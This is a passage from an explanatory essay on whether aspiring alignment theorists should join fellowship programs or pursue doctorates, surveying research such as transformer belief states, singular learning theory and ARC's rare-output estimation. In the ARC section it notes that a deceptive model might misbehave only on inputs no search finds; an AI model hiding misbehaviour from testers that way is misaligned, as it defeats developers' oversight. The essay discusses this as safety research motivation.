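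Caspar Oesterheld also worked on alignment-related theory during his doctorate, with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Their *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) is about agents that judge an action only by what it causes. In its example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in every box she expects the buyer not to take.

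The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the buyer reasons that the choice can't change them. The seller can have predicted at most one box, so at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to the buyer, who therefore pays $1 for it. But if the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time, the chosen box contains $3 only a quarter of the time. On average, it is worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents per purchase.

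The paper appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, where it could reach philosophers who don't read alignment forums. Oesterheld had already written a long paper on decision theory in 2017, before his doctorate, so he could find his own problems before any supervisor taught him to. Selection therefore affects this comparison as well.

### The cases side by side

| Result | Authors' earlier or current training | Program | Time taken | Venue |
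|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Goodhart | Kwa had studied computer science and spent a year at MIRI | MATS, after the first theorem | 14 months from first post to preprint, 19 to conference | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Factored space models | Garrabrant had a mathematics doctorate; PIBBSS doesn't give Wache's degree | PIBBSS, for Wache's part | About 6 months for the fellow, over 3 years for the theory | Preprint, 2024 |
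| String machines | Cataltepe worked with Kosoy, a doctoral student | MATS | About 4 months from the start of the program | Preprint, 2024 |
| Imprecise bandits | Kosoy was a graduate student and an experienced researcher | None | About a year from preprint to journal | *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025 |
| Logical induction | Two doctorates, one graduate student, two without doctorates | None; written at MIRI | About a year after Garrabrant's doctorate | Preprint, 2016; short version at TARK 2017 |
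| Power-seeking | Turner was a doctoral student | None | 2 years from preprint to conference | NeurIPS 2021 |
| Money from causal decision theorists | Oesterheld was a doctoral student | None | Published during the doctorate | *The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2021 |

The first three rows are papers that prove theorems and have at least one author whom the program counts as a fellow. The other four are included because they belong to the same or neighboring agendas and are either well known or, in Kosoy's case, the mentor's own work. All seven are successes, so the table leaves out fellows who proved nothing and doctoral students who dropped out. The times start at different points because some projects have a dated first post and others have only a preprint.

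## What program alumni produced in the mathematics of neural networks

Unlike researchers in agent foundations, someone with a theory about neural networks can test it by training a small network in an afternoon. This lets people who couldn't prove the theorems contribute to mathematical research.

### Belief states in a transformer

Computational mechanics often studies data from a hidden Markov process. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so they can at best track a probability for each state. Those probabilities are the observer's belief state.

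Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain this with a three-state process in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. In S₀ the process emits 0 and moves to S₁. In S₁ it emits 1 and moves to Sᵣ. In Sᵣ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. The output therefore cycles through 0, 1 and a random bit.

Someone who starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose they then see a 1. The chance that the process was in S₁ and emitted a 1 is 1/3, in which case it is now in Sᵣ. The chance that it was in Sᵣ and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case it is now in S₀. It can't have been in S₀, which only emits 0. These chances add up to 1/2, and dividing by that total gives a new belief of 1/3 for S₀ and 2/3 for Sᵣ. In general, a belief η becomes

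η′ = η *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

after the symbol *x*, where entry (*i*, *j*) of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting *x* and moving to state *j* from state *i*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Symbols seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Next symbol is 0 | The one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
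| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The histories in the last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but very different predictions for the symbol after that. A network that learns only to predict the next symbol still has to distinguish the two histories, because the difference will affect its following prediction.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For Mess3, the process in the main experiment, the beliefs that a perfect observer can reach form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside the larger one. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on symbols from Mess3. They then recorded its activations, which were 64 numbers for each position in a sequence. Since they knew the process, they could calculate the correct belief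 *b* for each position, and they used linear regression to fit

*b* ≈ *W* *a* + *c*,

where *a* is the 64 activations, *W* is a matrix of 3 × 64 weights and *c* is three constants. The same 195 fitted numbers had to work for every sequence. When the researchers plotted the results, they got the predicted fractal.

Shai and colleagues tested whether regression with 64 dimensions could produce almost any shape by shuffling the beliefs so that each went with the wrong sequence. The fitted points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. They also fitted the map on 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design alone.

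A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The researchers found the close match only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

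All these processes had between three and five hidden states, while a process that generates ordinary language would have far more states than a network has dimensions. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses this geometry to update its predictions. At a hackathon in June 2024, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the two-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

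### How Simplex began

The theory behind the experiment, computational mechanics, was more than 20 years old, and one of the authors, Paul Riechers, had written his thesis on it. He did his doctorate in theoretical physics at UC Davis in the group of Jim Crutchfield, who led the theory's development. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to his MATS profile. Adam Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and more than a decade of experience in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford, according to MATS.

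Riechers and Shai described how their collaboration began to Filan (2024), in episode 36 of his podcast AXRP. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, sent Riechers an unsolicited message saying that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers replied that it wouldn't work, because the theory is about how things change over time, and a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, without loops. They kept talking, and Riechers came to think that the important changes were those from one position in the text to the next. Shai had come across the theory years earlier but had never found a use for it in neuroscience. After a frustrating day with his laboratory rats, he contacted Sarah Marzen, a researcher in the field, and the four of them began to meet.

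Riechers and Shai were both still working at universities, and neither was in a mentorship program. Riechers asked people in the industry how he could contribute, and some suggested MATS, though they thought it might be too junior for him. He joined in early 2024. He told Filan that it suited him because he was surrounded by people who understood machine learning, which had not been his strength. Shai had been a PIBBSS affiliate for six months by the time of the interview. The affiliate program is separate from the PIBBSS fellowship and, according to PIBBSS, pays established researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months.

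So the programs taught a physicist about neural networks and paid a neuroscientist while he changed fields, but they supplied neither the problem nor the mathematics. Ingrid would need exactly those two kinds of help. The programs may also have affected whether the work continued. Riechers was about to take a job in Spain that would have led to a permanent university post. He says he gave it up because the research was going well, so he might have done so without MATS, but having somewhere to go must have made the decision easier.

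Riechers and Shai founded Simplex in 2024 to continue the research. In an early funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, they proposed to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They proposed training a network on several hidden processes at once. The network would then have to infer both which process generated its input and that process's current state, and the theory describes how fast an ideal observer could do so.

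Shai described to Filan another possible experiment, which would give two ways to measure something vague, whether a network has grasped an abstraction. Two processes have the same hidden structure, but one emits As and Bs and the other emits Xs and Ys. If a network has learned that the structure is the same, its two belief triangles should line up inside it, and it should be able to predict sequences that mix the vocabularies even though it never saw one in training.

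Simplex reports that it has since published a paper at ICML on how a transformer's architecture limits the belief updates it can carry out. Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, describes Simplex as a grantee of Astera, a research foundation. In *AI Safety*, Astera calls Simplex its largest effort to make AI safer by understanding intelligence.

### Timaeus and its mathematician

Jesse Hoogland started with much less mathematical training. According to Timaeus, which he now leads, he had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had cofounded a health-technology company. His stream at MATS in winter 2022–23 had little to do with singular learning theory, but in MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* he says there is "life pre-MATS and life post-MATS".

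The same page credits him with developing the research agenda of developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training. But Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and an expert on singular learning theory and algebraic geometry, had established the agenda that Timaeus was founded to pursue. Hoogland helped organize the conferences, found the people and built the organization. Gietelink Oldenziel was also on the founding team, so the same doctoral student helped start both this line of research and the one on belief states.

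Most of Timaeus's papers build on the local learning coefficient. The learning coefficient λ in Watanabe's free-energy formula depends on the whole set of a model's best parameter settings. The local version measures how much the parameters can vary around one particular setting with little increase in loss, which is more useful for a trained network because training ends at a single setting.

Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, and its excess loss is *w*²(*w* − 1)⁴. Both *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 fit the data perfectly. Near 0 the loss behaves like *w*², so it stays below a small number ε for |*w*| < ε^(1/2), and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near 1 the loss is flatter. It behaves like (*w* − 1)⁴, so the region where it stays below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), and the coefficient is 1/4. With a uniform prior and *n* data points, a Bayesian's belief is proportional to exp(−*n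 w*²(*w* − 1)⁴). With 10,000 data points, about ten times as much of that belief is near 1 as near 0, and with 100 million it is about a hundred times as much.

Lau, Furman, Wang, Murfet and Wei introduced the local coefficient and a way to estimate it for neural networks. Hoogland, Wang and four colleagues then used the coefficient to follow small transformers through training, in a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A 2025 ICLR paper applied a refined version to individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. According to the summary in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), changes in the coefficient marked stages of learning in these networks.

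Murfet co-wrote all three papers with George Wang, who was a research assistant at Timaeus. According to Timaeus, Hoogland, Wang, another research assistant, a group at Melbourne and some independent researchers did the early work together. The mathematicians at Melbourne could explain what λ means and when an estimate of it makes sense, while others trained the networks and wrote the code. Timaeus also released its methods as a software package with introductory notebooks, so a newcomer who can't follow Watanabe's proof can still estimate λ for a network and look for changes during training.

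The research has since moved from observing training toward influencing it. *Patterning* (2026) uses the local coefficient to predict which algorithm a network will favor when several fit the training data equally well. It uses a second quantity, the susceptibility, to relate the network's internal structure to its data. If this works on large models, developers might be able to choose training data that leads to the algorithm they want.

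λ is harder to check in larger models. Researchers know from other experiments what some small networks compute, so they can compare λ with those computations. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to compare λ with. Timaeus limited its claims early on, writing that not all structure need form in distinct stages, only enough to make the approach useful.

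Other researchers have taken up parts of the research agenda. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves limits on the local learning coefficient for one class of networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain how networks learn, treats the singular learning theory community as working toward its authors' goal with different tools. This recognition is not yet evidence that the agenda will succeed.

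MATS can fairly claim to have brought Hoogland into the field. It didn't train him in algebraic geometry, and he didn't need to learn it well enough to be first author on a paper, because Murfet already knew it. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the same winter cohort, also founded an organization, Apollo Research.

### Rare outputs at ARC

ARC hosted Gabriel Wu as a visiting researcher while he was an undergraduate at Harvard. He worked closely on a single question with his coauthor Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory from Leeds, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

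Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability of very rare model behaviors in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If a model misbehaves on one in a billion inputs, a tester who tries a million will probably not see it happen. Such a rare failure still matters if millions of people use the model, or if one of them is looking for an input that causes it.

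They fed random strings of tokens to three small transformers and ran the models about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities of possible next tokens. For each model and type of string, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so simply counting how often a token appeared would nearly always give zero.

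One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution is given a thousandth of the weight. This works well as long as the search finds some inputs that trigger the output.

The other family of methods doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the rare output. Its main method splits the network's final activation into two parts, *a* and *b*, which are uncorrelated across the samples. Suppose the rare output occurs only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large once in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, both are large once in 100 million inputs. None of the 65,536 samples is likely to have both, but about six or seven will have a large *a* and about as many will have a large *b*. Wu and Hilton pair every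 *a* with every *b* to get more than four billion artificial samples. About 43 of these have both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million.

The method's weak point is its assumption of independence. For a random point on a circle of radius 1, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 0.9 about 14% of the time. Treating them as independent gives a probability of about 2% that both exceed 0.9, but no point on the circle meets that condition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar distortion in real activations, where the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

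Both families beat simple sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. ARC still preferred to develop the other, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior. Developers who can find one can already train the model on it, but a deceptive model might misbehave only on inputs that no search will find.

The paper was a spotlight at ICLR 2025, and ARC called it the organization's first empirical paper. Gabriel Wu had no doctorate, but he had already written a theory paper on error-correcting codes with Sumegha Garg and Madhu Sudan. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, also contributed before he left in April 2024. He has since returned. In 2025, Wu completed an undergraduate thesis at Harvard on related estimators under Sitan Chen, and most of the research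 for it came from his time at ARC. So ARC supplied the problem and much of the supervision, and Harvard examined the thesis, which is roughly what Tomas wants from a summer program.

### Estimating an average without sampling

After this paper, ARC moved to networks simple enough to prove things about. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, took a network with known random weights and asked for its average output over random inputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, a different person from Gabriel Wu. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple function to each result.)

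People normally answer such a question by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Wu and colleagues instead calculate how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next. They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

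Suppose 200 neurons each read their own standard normal input and output it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The next neuron adds 100 of these outputs, subtracts the other 100, and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. What is its average output?

1. Each of the 200 outputs has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
2. The total therefore has mean 0 and variance 200 × 0.341, or about 68.2, which is a standard deviation σ of 8.26.
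3. If the total were exactly normal, the average of its positive part would be σ/√(2π), or about 3.294.
4. The total isn't quite normal, and the true answer is about 3.292. The fourth cumulant supplies most of this correction.

Even without the correction, the estimate is within 0.05% of the true value. Random sampling would need about 8.5 million inputs to get an expected error that small. The estimate is accurate because the network is wide, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to normally distributed. With two neurons instead of 200, the same shortcut gives 0.329 when the true answer is 0.282, an error of 17%.

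Real networks are harder because the neurons in a layer share their inputs and so depend on each other. But in a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, typically around 1/√*n* for a network of width *n*, so terms with high powers of it soon become negligible. Wu and colleagues update the cumulants through every layer up to a maximum order, which they raise for more accuracy.

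They proved that sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to bring the average squared error down to the order of ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in the neurons, and an error target ε² of order 1/*n*² or smaller. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, using the more usual function from the example above, their methods beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage in estimating rare events grew as the events got rarer.

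All this concerns random weights, but a trained network is useful because its weights aren't random. In his 2026 overview of the agenda for ARC, Mike Winer says the researchers don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem about structure in weights, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

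### Whether ARC resembles a doctoral group

Five of the 2026 paper's six authors are listed as full-time researchers at ARC, and the sixth, George Robinson, had worked with ARC before. Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week research visit, describes Winer as a physics postdoc. Wilson Wu had already worked on singular learning theory and on short proofs about what networks do, according to MATS's *Wilson Wu*.

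This is like a doctoral group in several ways. A few senior people with doctorates set the direction, and everyone works on connected problems. One project leads to the next, as when the work on rare outputs in language models led to the work on random networks about two years later. People can also stay for a long time. One ARC researcher wrote in 2025 about the progress made since their internship there in 2022, a period as long as some British doctorates.

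David Matolcsi found three months at MATS too short to master infra-Bayesianism. He later became a researcher at ARC, contributed to joint work on estimation, and knew ARC's agenda well enough to write a sequence of posts on its obstacles. He has since left for the European AI Office. He probably learned to criticize a research agenda mostly by working on one for longer than a fellowship lasts.

Winer writes that ARC can hand out some problems to academics because each of them already understands a particular kind of function. One could extend the results to transformers, another to Turing machines. The problem of handling real data currently requires too much background to hand out this way. A three-month fellow could therefore work on a well-defined extension, but is less likely to get far with the questions the agenda depends on.

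ARC still lacks some of what a university department provides. Nobody outside the group examines a long piece of work by each member, and its researchers depend on one agenda. Christiano thinks that if the technical bet fails, ARC will quite possibly find out within 6 to 12 months. That is quick for a research organization, but someone who had just joined to learn the subject would have to start again, whereas a doctoral student whose problem fails can turn to other problems in the department.

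### What the successes have in common

All three lines of research involved someone with a doctorate who knew the relevant mathematics, funding that continued after the first project, and experiments. These weren't all in place at the start, so they aren't a recipe for such research.

The mathematical expertise came first, and much of the funding came after there were results to show. Riechers had studied computational mechanics for years before he thought about transformers, and Murfet was an expert in singular learning theory before Timaeus existed. Astera's support for Simplex followed a striking result, so the funding may be as much a consequence of success as a cause. The funding also did not have to follow the same person. Gabriel Wu went back to Harvard and later joined OpenAI, but the research continued because ARC had staff to do it.

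Magdalena Wache worked on factored space models at PIBBSS. The project is a useful test because it had a mathematician with a doctorate and more than one source of support, but no experiments. It still led to a complete paper, so a fellow can do worthwhile mathematics without training any networks. But the main theorem already existed, and the project lacked the small, separate tasks that newcomers can share when a theory makes predictions about any trained network.

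Not having a mathematician as a mentor seems to matter more, although the evidence is thinner. Dovetail's first fellowship produced no papers. Its mentor was still learning graduate mathematics, but the fellowship also had no experiments and only a short extension, so it is unclear which of these held the fellows back. However, Kwa and Drake Thomas published their first theorem on Goodhart's law without close supervision. The proof needed careful probability but no specialized theory, and a strong graduate can manage that without an expert.

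As in agent foundations, the known cases are mostly successes. No program has published a list of fellows who produced nothing despite having money, experiments and a good mathematician to work with.

For Marta, the encouraging examples are Hoogland and Gabriel Wu, who became first authors in mathematical research without a doctorate. She could look for a mentor with a well-developed theory that makes untested predictions. She would probably finish something in a few months, and she would learn what the theorems mean by seeing where they fail. But in each of these collaborations someone else had the deeper mathematical training, and Marta would need to do more than run experiments if she wants to fill that role.

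## Credentials, jobs and the timing of a doctorate

When Marta applies for a job after her fellowship, an employer who understands the mathematics can read her theorem about trust. Many employers and funders can't, or have too many applications to try, so they look for evidence they can check faster.

### What a degree tells an employer

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. In a 1973 model, Michael Spence showed that a degree can identify able people even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able people find it much harder to earn. A mathematics doctorate meets that condition fairly well.

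Suppose 100 people apply for a research grant and 20 of them could do good theoretical work. Twelve of those 20 have doctorates, and so do 12 of the other 80. If a funder knows only that an applicant has a doctorate, the chance that the applicant could do good theoretical work is 12/24, or 50%. For an applicant without a doctorate, the chance is 8/76, or about 11%.

A mentor's reference could close most of this gap. Suppose all 76 applicants without doctorates had the same mentor, who strongly recommends 70% of good fellows and 10% of the others. On average, 5.6 good applicants and 6.8 others would have a strong reference, so an applicant with one would have a 45% chance of being good (5.6/12.4). If the mentor strongly recommended 35% of the others instead of 10%, that chance would fall to 19%.

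A reference is worth much more to a reader who knows how freely the mentor gives praise. Researchers at ARC may know this about Abram Demski, but a university hiring committee probably doesn't. A doctoral student's reference usually comes from a supervisor who has watched them work for years, whereas Marta's mentor would have known her for ten weeks.

Alumni of MATS credited the program with both skills and credentials. In its 2025 survey, which attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni, 32 people said the program had increased their research or technical skill, 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 cited professional connections, and 21 cited a mentor's reference. The unsigned commentary on the results claims that connections and résumé "dominate the list", but skill was the most common answer.

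The three answers about contacts and credentials add up to 75, more than twice the figure for skill, but they could have come from as few as 30 people. Some people must have given more than one answer, because the whole list adds up to 126 and only 123 people took the survey. The same page's employment figures are even harder to use, because they list all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at leading AI companies and 94% of the same people as working at AI safety organizations.

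### What employers of theorists ask for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't ask for a degree, but it wants a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. Most of its researchers first join as visitors, typically for ten weeks, so both sides can see whether they suit each other.

ARC said in a 2025 notice that it was open to people with no research record. Applicants on the theoretical side took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. ARC expected to invite a third to a half of its visitors to stay full-time.

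ARC can ignore credentials because its staff can judge the mathematics and then watch a visitor work for ten weeks. People who want a permanent job from the start have to meet a higher standard. In 2025, ARC expected to make such offers only to applicants with a "legible research track-record".

Marta could also reach ARC through its MATS stream. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists two essential requirements: mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027. This is the clearest path from a short program to a theory job without a doctorate. Still, at least three of the stream's five mentors have doctorates, so she would be competing with people who have much more training.

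Universities are much stricter about requiring a doctorate. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advertised a one-year post that combined theory with experiments and included mentoring doctoral students. Applicants had to hold a doctorate when they applied and name three referees. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide with some material from 2023, theoretical safety research doesn't always require a doctorate, but an academic career practically does.

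Other employers prefer a doctorate but accept some alternatives. In its April 2026 hiring round, Timaeus wanted theorists with at least a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, and preferably a doctorate. Marta's master's degree would have met the minimum. Timaeus also offered a faster process to some strong applicants from earlier rounds, including application rounds for programs like MATS. Simplex's *Research Scientist* (2026) calls a doctorate "typical but not required" if an applicant has gained depth in another way.

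Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, could soon become the largest employer in the field, as it wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders include Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland from Timaeus and Geoffrey Irving from the AI Security Institute. For its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* post, Resolution asks for either a doctorate or a record of rigorous research, plus two or three referees. The post isn't for mathematicians, but a doctorate in mathematics is accepted.

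Marta's lack of experience is probably a bigger obstacle than her lack of a degree. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentorship. It acknowledges that this could hurt their opportunities, particularly if it also hires the researchers who might otherwise have mentored them. It would like the field to create something like postdoctoral positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, but hasn't said it will offer any.

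The British government's AI Security Institute has advertised jobs running experiments on AI models without listing a degree requirement. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a notice with a May 2026 deadline, the institute asks for a record of good relevant work and accepts blog posts as evidence. Marta's explanatory posts might count, but because the job is experimental, the notice doesn't show what the institute would require of a theorist.

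| Employer and post | Is a doctorate needed? | Other evidence the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, visiting researcher | No | A strong theoretical background |
| AI Security Institute, experimental researcher | Not listed | Publicly visible work |
| Simplex, research scientist | No, but typical | Depth in a quantitative field |
| Resolution, philosophy program | No, with a research record | Two or three referees |
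| Timaeus, theorist | Preferred | At least a graduate degree |
| UC Berkeley, research scientist | Yes | Three referees |

Kosoy took a similar view to Simplex's when she hired a mathematician some years ago. Her *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* required applicants to have proved original, nontrivial theorems. She expected the typical candidate to have a doctorate but didn't require one. Requiring original theorems excludes most people who have only taken courses, whatever their degree.

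AI systems that prove theorems may make employers value experience even more. Timaeus reports that its main bottleneck is now checking and directing AI systems' work. It compares this to supervising graduate students and looks for applicants with that experience. Few people have supervised students by the end of a doctorate, let alone a fellowship. But doctoral students spend years finding mistakes in their own proofs.

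### Living on grants

Marta planned to support herself with grants, and funders have backed people like her. In 2024, fellows generally paid for the MATS extension with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Only about a tenth of their cohort held doctorates, so these funders evidently didn't require one. They could rely partly on MATS's screening of applicants.

The extension didn't lead to secure jobs for everyone. Of the 18 fellows MATS followed up with about five months later, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a job at a safety organization and thought it "probably only happened because of MATS".

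EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will mainly support technical safety and governance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered up to £1 million per grant through its Alignment Project, which has closed to applications. According to *The Alignment Project*, a similar program is unlikely in 2026, but AISI expects more academic grants. People with a university position will presumably find these easier to get.

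There is also a lot of new money for established researchers. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution will pass on a small part to outside research and shared infrastructure. Marta might get some of that, but a series of grants may not last as long as a doctoral stipend.

### Combining a program with a doctorate

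Marta could do a program first and a doctorate later, as some people do. In its follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 22% of the 18 participants, or about four people, were pursuing a doctorate. Some of them may have started it before they joined MATS.

Someone who does the program first can find out whether they enjoy the research before committing to about six years of it. They may also learn which professors could supervise a thesis on alignment. Doing the program first needn't delay the doctorate if it ends in time to apply. Applications to American departments for the following autumn are usually due in December or January, around when the main MATS autumn program finishes. Marta could do ten weeks of research, apply, and start her doctorate nine months later.

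Her mentor's reference might not help much with that application. 80,000 Hours advises applicants for machine-learning doctorates to get references from academics they have worked with. Mathematics departments will probably also give more weight to a professor they know than to a researcher at a nonprofit. Marta should also ask her master's thesis supervisor for a letter.

Tomas would do a program during his doctorate. He could begin an alignment project under a mentor in the summer, then return to his department, where he would have a stipend and enough time to finish the proof and answer referees. The result might become a thesis chapter, if his supervisor agrees. He would also have references from both the program and his department. His biggest risk is having two unfinished projects, so he should ask his supervisor before the summer whether the new one can count toward the thesis.

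Ingrid did her doctorate first, so she already has the credential and the mathematical depth, and her mentor can spend the whole fellowship on alignment. She can't recover the years she spent on an unrelated thesis, although her expertise may suit problems that nobody else in the program can solve. She might not need to leave academia, since Timaeus has announced a program for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to contribute while keeping their jobs.

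### Whether there is time

A doctorate begun in autumn 2027 would end in 2032 if it took five years, or in 2033 if it took the American median time for mathematics. A British one might end by 2030 or 2031.

Some forecasters expect major changes well before that. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project give median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, roughly an AI system that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. If the earlier date is right, Marta would still be taking graduate courses when such a system arrives.

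The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By then Marta could have been working for 18 years after her doctorate. But the institute's definition is demanding, because AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had arrived.

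These forecasts are about different events, so they are compatible. An AI company might automate its programming in 2029, long before AI systems outperform good lawyers and teachers. Neither date is a deadline for mathematical alignment. Theorems could stop being useful before AGI if companies have already decided how to build it, or remain useful afterwards if people still need to decide which systems to trust.

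Iliad argues that short timelines call for bringing people in quickly. This argument is strong for Ingrid, who could begin useful research almost immediately, but weaker for Marta, because joining the field earlier doesn't make her ready to contribute earlier.

The simplest reply to Iliad is that doctoral students do research before they graduate. 80,000 Hours argues that people shouldn't treat a doctorate as pure delay, because they would spend most of their first couple of years in any career learning, and a student with a good mentor and topic may do work as useful as they would have done elsewhere. It also suggests that most theoretical safety jobs below research lead are probably in academia, including doctoral positions. A doctoral place may therefore be one of the few jobs available to a theorist.

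Suppose that without a doctorate Marta would produce one unit of useful research a year from autumn 2027. With one, she would produce half a unit a year during the five years of the doctorate, then one and a half units a year because she is better trained. By autumn 2032 she would have produced 2.5 units instead of 5, and she would catch up in 2037. If her doctoral research were worthless, she wouldn't catch up until 2042.

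Suppose alignment theory is equally likely to stop being useful in 2030 or in 2050. Without the doctorate, she would produce 3 units in the first case and 23 in the second, for an average of 13. With it, she would produce 1.5 or 29.5, for an average of 15.5. The doctorate gives the higher average, even though there is a 50% chance she would regret it. These numbers are invented. If the doctorate raised her later output to only 1.1 units a year, she would produce more on average without it.

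The calculation also treats every unit of research as equally valuable. Work finished shortly before companies build very powerful systems might be worth far more, especially if few people are doing it, which favors Iliad's position. But some research can be useful only if there is plenty of time. Agent foundations still lacks agreed definitions, and a theory that takes 15 years to develop won't help anyone in 2030. If Marta wants to work on that theory, she should plan mainly for the case in which very powerful AI arrives late, because that is when her work could matter, and in that case she has time for a doctorate.

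Resolution disagrees that theory must be slow. It thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years and hopes to use AI systems to speed up theoretical research enough to affect how companies build it. But it says people learn to choose theorems and experiments well through long experience and intensive mentorship, and it is hiring people who already have both. So even if Resolution is right about the timing, Marta couldn't meet its needs by doing a ten-week program instead of a doctorate.

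Her choice is also less final than the forecasts make it seem. 80,000 Hours points out that a student can drop out fairly easily if she learns that there is less time than expected. In the United States, she might leave with another master's degree and a couple of years of graduate mathematics. Turning down a doctoral place is harder to reverse, because she would usually have to apply again and wait for the next autumn.

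If ARC offered Marta a permanent job after a visit, she would have good reason to take it and postpone the doctorate. She would be paid to do research with experienced mathematicians, which is much of what she wanted from a doctorate. A ten-week fellowship with no promised extension is a much weaker reason to turn down a good supervisor, especially if she can do the fellowship first and still start her doctorate in autumn 2027.
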